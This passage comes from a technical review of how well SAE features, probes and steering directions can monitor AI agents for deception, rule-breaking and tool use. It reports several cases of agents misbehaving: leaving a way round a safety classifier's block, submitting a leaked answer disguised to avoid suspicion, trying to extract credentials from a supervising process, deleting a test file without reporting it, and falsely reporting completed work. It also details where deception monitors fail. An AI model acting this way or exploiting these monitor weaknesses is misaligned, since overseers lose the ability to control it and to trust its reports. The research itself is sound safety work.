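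The feature's explanation may imply more than its activations support. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web page about the card, reports that the feature activates on terms like "dishonest". The feature might respond to plans that resemble cheating or just to words about wrongdoing, and neither would show that the model feels guilt.

In another episode, the model searched the file system for anything about how its work would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature explained as "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. The explanation fits the model's behavior, but anyone reading the search commands could have reached the same conclusion.

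Two sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are better evidence that features can reflect more than the words in a transcript. In one, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model agreed with the block, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active while it wrote this, although the text mentioned none of them.

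In the second session, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran an overly broad search and accidentally saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked figure, with a wider confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

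Both cases come from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic chose them because the model misbehaved. Anthropic doesn't report how often the same features are active in similar sessions where nothing goes wrong.

Anthropic's later system card, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), says its interpretability analyses indicate that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. The earlier case studies support a narrower conclusion. In the permissions case, Anthropic concludes that the features track the model getting round a check, but not a belief that doing so is wrong.

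### Features that both promote and prevent an action

Anthropic's steering experiments show that a feature's explanation can be right about the topic but misleading about what will happen next. In one Claude Code session, the user wanted the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the model said so, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched for access tokens, and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of the process supervising it. A feature for unsafe or risky code was active on and off throughout the session, and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

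Anthropic reran the session many times with this feature turned up or down. Turning it up strongly suppressed the search for credentials, because the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to go on. Turning it down also suppressed the search, because the model never considered looking for credentials and carried on by ordinary means. In some other settings, turning up a feature of this kind moderately made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

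Anthropic interprets these features as representing both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it. In this view, weak activation introduces the idea, while strong activation triggers a refusal. In support, Anthropic found that the ten emotion directions most similar to the unsafe-code feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the similarity is slight, with a cosine of 0.13 for those three. The feature was active in the original session and the model still went ahead with the action, so the feature's natural activation was presumably too weak to cause a refusal. An alarm tied to this feature could go off when a model is about to break a rule or when it is about to refuse.

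Anthropic built its emotion directions from stories whose characters felt each emotion, and tested them on coding sessions cut off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did directions for careful personalities such as "perfectionist". Without any steering, the directions for positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before pauses for thought in otherwise similar sessions. The directions built from fiction therefore had a consistent effect on an agent, but someone who knew only their names would probably have predicted the opposite effect.

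Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training, so the result of steering a feature in one snapshot of a model is weak evidence of what steering it will do in the next.

The SAE also seems to have lacked at least one relevant feature. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files, and didn't mention this when it reported success. Activation verbalizers, models that describe an activation in free text, produced references to a grader on about 10% of the tokens. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active, but Anthropic found no feature for graders. It suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. Verbalizers can invent details, so the model may not have been representing a grader at all, but Anthropic considers this less likely because the references were so frequent.

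Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness from prompts that openly describe a situation as a test, paired with versions that don't. On simulated audits where nothing mentioned testing, the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizers. Prompts that mention a test may be a poor basis for detecting when a model suspects it is being tested.

### Using one model's features to read another's transcripts

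Researchers can avoid part of the ambiguity by running the transcripts through a different model that only reads them. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using transcripts from Qwen3-235B while training it to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They split the transcripts into overlapping chunks of 1,024 tokens and passed these to Gemma 3 27B, which has a public SAE with 262,000 features. They looked for features that became more or less common during training.

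The features describe the text as Gemma represents it, so they can't show anything that Qwen3 left out of its reasoning and messages. Yan and colleagues counted activations only in the agent's own turns, not in the system prompt or tool outputs. If a feature for betrayal becomes more common under these conditions, the agent is at least writing about betrayal more often.

Many individual features were too minor to be useful, so the researchers had a language model rate each one for interest, discard the dull ones and group the rest by meaning. One group contained four features about the agent speaking as Napoleon or another emperor. The researchers compared the resulting hypotheses about training with those from a more direct method, in which language models summarised the transcripts.

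Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the hypotheses. Yan and colleagues then tested whether a hypothesis was useful in practice by showing language models two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which was which, with and without the hypothesis. They repeated the test with 32 volunteers on a smaller selection of hypotheses.

| Source of the hypothesis | Experts found it helpful | Experts found it easy to apply | Significantly helped language models | Helped volunteers |
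|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of SAE features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Summaries by language models | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The experts liked the summaries best, but these helped least in practice. The test may have favoured SAE features, because they describe local details that fit in a short excerpt, while the summaries describe strategies that unfold over a whole game. The test with language models was also fairly generous, since one excerpt in each pair came from text where the feature was on. (The three examples that Yan and colleagues give for single features all miss the usual threshold for significance, which makes the count of nine hard to assess.)

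Results for volunteers ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28, with only about 15 responses per hypothesis. The largest loss came from a hypothesis about negotiating in foreign languages, partly because several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign text. An explanation that is true of a training run can mislead someone who applies it to a passage where the feature is inactive.

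Yan and colleagues checked some features directly on agent text. Late in training, the agent started sending duplicate messages, which earned a small reward, and writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Two SAE features tracked these behaviours, and simple text searches for duplicates gave similar counts. The searches would have been enough to monitor the behaviours, but the researchers discovered them through the features.

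One feature's activity also differed between a successful and a failed training run before their rewards did. The feature, which is related to the tool for ending a phase of the game, became more active from the sixth batch of the successful run but stayed flat in the failed run. The rewards diverged only at the ninth batch. The researchers compared the runs after both were over, and counting calls to the tool would presumably have shown much the same thing.

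They also gave an untrained Qwen3 agent ten of the hypotheses as advice. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, which they report as significant ($t = 2.91$, $p = 0.006$). That $t$ value corresponds to 20 games in each condition, but they describe only ten. With ten games in each, the same averages and standard deviations give a $t$ of about 2.06, just short of significance.

### Probes for tool need and risk

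Most steps in an agent's work involve no misbehaviour, only a choice about whether to use a tool. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built two probes that read SAE features just before an agent acts. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether a tool call's risk will be low, medium or high.

The researchers used public SAEs for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged each model's activations over the last 32 tokens before the step, and combined features from several layers. The training examples came from Nemotron, a set of tool-use transcripts from Nvidia. Keywords in the tools' names determined the risk labels, with searching labeled low risk, writing a file medium, and changing a password or running a shell command high.

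Tatsat and Shater then tested the probes unchanged on another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The last column of the table shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

| Test | Model | SAE features | Raw activations | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, Nemotron | GPT-OSS | 75.3% | 81.8% | 51.5% |
| Tool need, Nemotron | Gemma | 71.4% | 81.0% | 50.9% |
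| Tool risk, Nemotron | GPT-OSS | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Tool risk, Nemotron | Gemma | 88.5% | 96.3% | 86.7% |
| Tool need, BFCL | GPT-OSS | 87.7% | 84.7% | About 88% |
| Tool need, BFCL | Gemma | 77.7% | 81.9% | About 88% |
| Tool risk, BFCL | GPT-OSS | 46.6% | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Tool risk, BFCL | Gemma | 43.7% | 52.9% | Not reported |

The tool-need probes clearly work on Nemotron, where about half of the steps need a tool. They also flagged about three-quarters of the cases where GPT-OSS should have called a tool and did not, but they wrongly flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

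The BFCL result looks like successful transfer until one takes the class balance into account. Tatsat and Shater don't report what share of BFCL steps need a tool, but it follows from how the agents behaved. GPT-OSS made the right choice on 83.6% of all steps. It called a tool on 89.2% of the steps that needed one, and held back on 43.7% of the steps that did not. If $t$ is the share of steps that need a tool, then

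$$0.892\,t + 0.437\,(1 - t) = 0.836$$

and $t$ is about 0.88. Gemma's figures give the same answer. Someone who assumed that every step needs a tool would therefore have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma probe by ten points. The probes might still rank the steps well, but it would take an AUROC or a full breakdown of their errors to show this.

Tatsat and Shater also conclude from BFCL that the probes' thresholds need recalibrating. They base this on how often the agents called a tool on steps that needed none, which was 56.3% of those steps for GPT-OSS and 98.5% for Gemma. However, those rates describe the agents' behaviour, not the probes' predictions.

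Accuracy is misleading for the risk probes on Nemotron too, but here it understates how well they work. Their accuracy is barely higher than that of always answering "low risk", which would find none of the high-risk calls, but the probes found about 70% of them. Their macro-F1 scores, calculated from the published counts, are 0.70 and 0.67, although the main results list 0.64 and 0.62.

On BFCL, the risk probes agreed with the labels less than half the time. In Tatsat and Shater's example of a trading session, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps high risk, including two that only looked up an order and an account. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since the researchers had to fit BFCL's tools into categories they had designed for Nemotron.

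### What the explanations add to a probe

Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that raw activations gave more accurate probes on Nemotron. They prefer SAE features because an auditor can look up what triggered a warning. For tool need, these are the explanations of the top five features in each model:

| GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| mathematical expressions, numbers | punctuation, numbers, list sequences |
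| numbers and numerical data | numerical data: quantities, years |
| legal and formal language | high-freq common words, punctuation |
| numerical values, sequences | professional training, evaluative terms |
| coordinates, measurements | nouns: projects, systems, structures |

None of these mentions a tool, a missing piece of information or a decision. An auditor who asked why the probe predicted a tool call would learn that the text contained numbers. That may be a useful clue, because requests with many numbers often need a calculator or a data lookup. But then the probe has partly learned what tool-use requests look like in Nemotron, and requests elsewhere may look different. The features might also behave differently in agent transcripts than their explanations suggest, and nobody has checked.

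Two of the five GPT-OSS features, the ones for legal language and for coordinates, are also among the top five for tool risk, so the same explanations would appear as evidence for two different warnings. Gemma's risk features make more sense, since all five concern passwords, accounts or logging in. That is partly because the high-risk labels include tools with names like "modifypassword". A request for advice on choosing a password might well activate these features even if no risky action follows.

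A list of top features also covers only a small part of what the probe uses. The tool-need probe for GPT-OSS has 200 features, and the one for Gemma has 2,000. Tatsat and Shater switched off the top features in the probe's input on ten steps per model. Removing the top ten changed four of the ten predictions for GPT-OSS, but removing the top 200 changed only one for Gemma. (They altered what the probe saw and left the model alone, so this doesn't reveal whether the features affect the agent's choice.)

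A model's activations contain information about whether a task needs a tool, even if the explanations don't show it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict this from the raw activations of six models at the last token of the prompt. They counted a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong without one. The probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 on new tasks of the same types. It was still at least 0.83 among tasks of the same difficulty level, so the probes were not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

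The models often failed to act on this information. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could solve without a tool. When Sun and colleagues used the probe's prediction to choose the opening sentence of each reply, such as one saying that no tool was necessary, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. A monitor that reads tool need from activations may therefore correctly detect whether a task requires a tool but still be wrong about whether the agent will call one.

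### A direction that controls tool calls

Gong and colleagues looked in the model's activations for the decision to call a tool. They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the model called a tool only for the first prompt. For Qwen3-8B, they took the layer 24 activations at the last token of each prompt in 300 pairs. They then subtracted the average for "discuss" prompts from the average for "write" prompts to get a direction, $\mu$, the same method used to find the refusal direction.

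Adding the direction $\mu$ to the activation made the model start a tool call on every new "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call on every new "write" prompt. The direction worked equally well for web searches, database queries and emails, with new verbs and tool schemas. But those prompts kept the same general layout, and the researchers rescaled the direction for each kind of task.

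τ²-Bench is a harder test because its transcripts are long, with many tools and many earlier turns. Gong and colleagues built a direction for each of seven models and applied it to the benchmark without adjustment. They also tried to prevent tool calls on requests that imply a task without stating an action, such as "Is it true that ...?".

| Model | Calls prevented, τ²-Bench | Calls caused, τ²-Bench | Calls prevented, implied requests |
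|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% |

Random directions of the same size never caused a call on τ²-Bench and prevented at most 17%. This is the strongest evidence so far that a direction found on short, artificial prompts can keep its effect in long agent transcripts. But the effect is uneven, and success in one column doesn't predict success in another. Qwen3.5-4B had an advantage because Gong and colleagues built its direction from τ²-Bench conversations, yet adding the direction caused a call only 7.5% of the time. The results for implied requests are less certain for some models. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, a random direction at one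 and a half times the normal strength prevented 74% of calls.

The experiment tests only whether the reply starts with a tool call, not whether the model picks the right tool or uses it safely. A monitor that only reads activations along $\mu$ might do better or worse than these interventions.

To see where the direction comes from, Gong and colleagues used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but break down what a layer computes instead of the activation it receives. The template had already made a tool call likely, and most of the difference came from features for verbs like "discuss" that push against a call. The researchers had expected to find features for "write" that push the model towards one. Switching off five of the "discuss"-type features made Qwen3-8B start a tool call on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts. The researchers summarise the dominant features in the layer that contributes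 most as "Analysis-verbs", which fairly describes the text that activates them but not their role in suppressing tool calls.

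## Probes used outside their training data

A probe has no written explanation, but its name serves as one. Calling a direction a "deception probe" implies that it tracks deception wherever deception occurs, even if its developers trained it only on short statements that a model was told to make honestly or dishonestly. This section focuses mainly on deception probes because researchers have tested them more than most others. There is direct evidence on how they transfer to conversations, but only partial evidence for agents.

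### How a probe learns the wrong cue

The training labels for a deception probe show which examples are deceptive but not why. If deceptive and honest examples also differ in some other way, the probe will use both differences and give more weight to whichever is clearer in the activations.

Take an invented training set in which every deceptive reply also breaks one of the model's instructions and no honest reply does. Suppose that deception raises one coordinate of the activation, $x_1$, by 1, that breaking an instruction raises another, $x_2$, by 2, and that both have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one gives the probe

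$$g(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$$

which is also the best linear probe for this training set. If the average scores of the two groups differ by $\Delta$ and the scores within each group have standard deviation $s$, then with normally distributed noise

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In training, $\Delta$ is $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ and $s$ is $\sqrt{5}$. The table compares this probe with one that reads only $x_1$.

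| Which replies break an instruction | Probe using both cues | Probe using deception only |
|---|---|---|
| The deceptive ones (training set) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| The honest ones | 0.17 | 0.76 |

Anyone who compared the two probes on held-out examples from the training set would pick the wrong one. The last row applies to any model whose instructions require it to mislead people, such as one acting as a company spokesperson, so it is less contrived than it may look.

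### Training on instructed lies

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a safety lab, built the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They tried to keep the probe from simply detecting false text. Each training pair contains the same partial statement, such as "The blue whale is the ...", once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The statement stops before it becomes true or false, so its text is identical in both cases and any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. The researchers hoped this difference would represent an intention to deceive.

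The probe transferred surprisingly well to more realistic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation) and concealing insider trading.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the code that set the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The error shouldn't affect the AUROC.

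### Deception defined by context and by content

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five versions of this probe on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, varying how they fitted the direction and how they combined tokens. Three versions separated held-out training pairs perfectly. The researchers then used two other sets of examples, which define deception differently.

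Each of the 27 scenarios in AI Liar has two versions with exactly the same question and answer. Only the context, given in the system prompt (the instructions that open a conversation), makes the answer honest in one version and deceptive in the other. Roleplaying instead defines deception by the content of the answer. Each of its 371 scenarios gives a character a reason to lie and pairs one honest answer with one deceptive answer to the same question.

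Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on AI Liar, and the best reached 0.992. The highest AUROC on Roleplaying was only 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this is because the training pairs also define deception by context.

The two kinds of test also allow different shortcuts. A probe can do well on AI Liar by detecting what the system prompt says about the situation, regardless of the answer. On Roleplaying, that probe would give both answers the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. Monitoring an agent is usually more like Roleplaying, because the task is to tell whether an agent with a reason to mislead the user actually did so.

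Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying with Llama 3.3 70B, so the size of the model may explain part of the weak result. But the same design can fail on the larger model too. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. (Many people would call this acting rather than lying, but the user reads the same falsehood either way.)

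In their first test, the true answers follow a normal system prompt and the false ones follow the character's prompt, so the prompt alone reveals the label. In the second, both answers follow the character's prompt. A third test separates truth from compliance with instructions. For example, the model has to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the probe compares a wrong answer in square brackets with a right one in round brackets. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate true answers as more deceptive:

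| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

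The fourth probe was trained on answers that differ only in content, and it barely changed when both answers followed the same prompt. This supports Bajwa and Poesio's explanation. But it did worst of all when the true answer broke an instruction, so this kind of training removes one shortcut and can leave another.

The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, so a true answer breaks the instruction. In the two-cue example, this is like adding honest replies that break instructions until $x_2$ has the same average in both groups. The difference between the averages then has no $x_2$ component, so the probe measures only deception. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to achieve the perfect score for compliance, so that result is unsurprising. The score of 0.976 is more impressive because the probe was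 not trained on characters with false beliefs.

There are probably other cues that nobody has identified. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

### One probe or several

One response to these failures is to train a separate probe for each type of deception. Natarajan and colleagues first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with variations of Apollo's design. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than subject matter. The result also means that two probes both called "deception probes" can perform very differently because their developers phrased the instructions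 differently.

The researchers then wrote instructions for specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best probe for each dataset. When they chose a probe using only half of a dataset, it was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance, which gives some support for matching. On artificial datasets for each type of deception, the probe with the corresponding name ranked in the top three for 8 of 16 types, compared with about three by chance. It beat Apollo's instructions for 12 of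 the 16.

The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models under pressure contradict the answers they give to neutral prompts. AUROC rose from 0.374, worse than chance, with Apollo's instructions to 0.697 with instructions about lying under pressure, so even the matched probe was fairly weak. Probes trained directly on the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain information that separates the two groups. However, some of that information may be shortcuts specific to each dataset.

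In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even if this means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe trained with Apollo's instructions flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This matches the compliance failure that von Klinski and colleagues measured.

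The more specific names can also be misleading. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The six probes therefore measure nearly the same thing, and an alarm from the "forgery" probe is weak evidence that anything was forged.

### Models trained to hide something

In most tests of deception probes, a prompt tells or encourages the model to lie. A more worrying case is a model that has learned to deceive during training. Cooney, Africa and Irving, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. Some assume the user is a woman and use feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only the denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise,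 since a model that has only learned to repeat a false sentence isn't lying.

The table gives median results for Apollo's probe and for Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's activation when it answers that question about its previous reply. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so random guessing would score 0.5.

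| Probe | Measure | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Apollo's | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| "Did you lie?" | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Apollo's probe was almost useless at its threshold, but it still ranked lies above honest replies three-quarters of the time. Part of the failure is therefore a shift in the scores, as with harmfulness probes in languages with little training data. The "Did you lie?" probe has the same AUROC as Apollo's on trained lies, so its advantage may come mainly from a better-placed threshold.

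The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts to give the secret about gender to models that had not been fine-tuned, Apollo's probe was still close to chance, so it probably doesn't transfer to this kind of lie at all. The other probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

A language model that read both the reasoning and the reply did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours that model because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

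Lie detectors were more accurate on more capable models, at least when the models were prompted to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, balanced accuracy rose with a general measure of capability for every detector tested (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71). Nobody has shown the same for models trained to lie.

### False reports by agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents report truthfully on what they did. The agents run errands in simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and music. In each of the 477 tasks, something puts pressure on the agent, such as a broken tool, a limit on queries or an order from someone in authority. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries and deleted no emails, then told the user it had deleted all the eligible ones.

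A language model compared each report with the record of what happened. It labelled a report *falsification* if the report contradicted the record, *concealment* if the report left out an important fact the agent knew, and *equivocation* if the report was evasive about a known problem. The labels don't depend on intent, so a careless false statement can count as falsification.

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each label and tested the probes on sessions by Gemini models. Outsiders can't read Gemini's activations, so the researchers replayed the sessions through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations instead. The last three columns show the share of deceptive sessions caught at three false positive rates:

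| Probe | Deceptive / other sessions | AUROC | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of 37 cases at a false positive rate of 1%. AUROC averages over all pairs of sessions, and it was high because most deceptive sessions scored above nearly all the others. A strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring honest turns, and only a few deceptive sessions scored above those.

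The false positive rates are per turn, and a session has 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would affect about 28% of honest sessions. The AUROC implies that the real figure was much lower, assuming that it compares whole sessions, as the counts suggest. At the 2% threshold, the probe missed 16 of the 37 deceptive sessions, or 43%. Any other session above the threshold outranks all 16. If a share $f$ of the other sessions is above it, at least $0.43f$ of all pairs are in the wrong order, and an AUROC of 0.979 allows only 2.1% of pairs to be. So

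$$f \le \frac{0.021}{0.43} \approx 0.05$$

and at most about 14 of the 295 other sessions would raise an alarm. False alarms must then be concentrated in a few sessions, which makes the probe more useful than the rate per turn suggests. The sample is small, however. With 37 cases, the share caught at the 2% threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

The results provide little evidence about whether a probe can transfer to agents from other text, because the training data closely matched the test data. It consisted of real agent sessions and artificial dialogues with simulated tool results. The probes also detect something in the model that reads the session. GLM's activations may reflect that the report contradicts an earlier tool result, but they can't show whether Gemini knew this or meant to mislead anyone. Yan and colleagues' study of Diplomacy games, which used Gemma to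 read another model's transcripts, has the same limitation. A more accurate name for the falsification probe might be "the reader notices a false report". People can still use such a probe to monitor models whose activations they can't access.

### SAE features and raw activations

Probes built on features don't consistently work better on new text than other probes, even though each feature ought to represent a single concept rather than a mixture of cues.

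Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features of Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some passages don't contain the answer. The best single features were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on raw activations. Results on four other datasets, where questions are unanswerable for different reasons, were mixed:

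| Dataset | Why a question has no answer | Result at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | The passage leaves out the fact | A few features match the linear probe |
| BoolQ | The passage comes from a similar question | The features do badly |
| Equations | A variable has no value | Several features and the linear probe do well |
| Celebrities | The model doesn't know the person | A few features do well, but the linear probe does badly |

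Combining more features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it worked no better than the best single feature. At layer 20, the SAE had good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but a search using SQuAD didn't find them. So the difficulty was often finding the right feature without examples of the new text. The model may also have no single concept of answerability, only several separate ones that people would call by the same name.

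*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* made a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, eight of which used a different kind of text for testing than for training. On those eight, probes on SAE features often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. One reason is that the "living room" feature's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French.

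The researchers also tested whether explanations could help reduce these losses. For each task, they had a language model rank the eight most useful features by the relevance of their explanations, so that features with irrelevant explanations could be dropped. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on changed text by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, while a third task, recognising politicians, needed all eight. These gains were small compared with the losses from changing the text. In most cases where performance fell, the features had relevant explanations but stopped working on the changed text.

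Explanations were better at exposing flaws in the data. A feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers could find the same flaw without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over the Pile and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. Explanations can also mislead, as with a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but had the explanation "names of researchers and scientific authors".

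Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probes also worked better on raw activations than on features when tested on their original dataset. Anthropic and Goodfire got better results from features when the test text differed from the probes' training text, perhaps because they had trained their SAEs on text from the relevant domain or language. A weak comparison can also make features look better than they are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAE probes that combined information from many tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, but on only 8.7% once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

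*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why probes and SAEs can both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose lying adds 1 to a probe's score and playing a role subtracts 0.6, because the two directions partly oppose each other. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches ordinary lies and ignores ordinary role-play, but misses a lie told in character, which scores 0.4. A better direction would fix this if there were only two concepts, but when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, there may be no single direction that works for every combination. An SAE should help by separating the concepts first, but its encoder often fails to recover them. The paper reports that a slower method, which searches for the best small set of concepts for each input, succeeds where SAEs fail.

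### Choosing directions that transfer

Two recent methods restrict a probe to a few directions before training it. This is meant to keep the useful part of the probe and discard cues specific to its training set.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on Roleplaying with Llama 3.1 8B. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and kept the top 100. For each one, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest, explained the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should carry over to other kinds of deception. No rating was above 6. The researchers kept the 19 directions that got a 6 in both of two runs and trained the probe on those alone. These are the AUROCs on two new kinds of deception:

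| Directions the probe can use | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by explanation | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The third row shows roughly the best result that choosing directions could achieve. Explanations closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. On another insider-trading test, ordinary training already worked well (0.874), so there was little room to improve.

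A probe restricted to the directions that an ordinary probe relied on most transferred no better than an unrestricted probe. This fits the two-cue example, in which the strongest cue in training was the wrong one. The study is also a rare case where explanations written from one dataset helped on another, perhaps because the language model judged only whether a contrast was general and didn't have to predict individual activations. The evidence comes from one small model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether changing these directions affects the model's behaviour.

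In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same ten questions in 16 roles. Eight were deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven were honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and one was a normal assistant. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which the 16 averages differ most. The first direction cleanly separated honest from deceptive characters. They then described every example in their datasets by its position along the first three directions, and trained probes on these three numbers instead of the whole activation.

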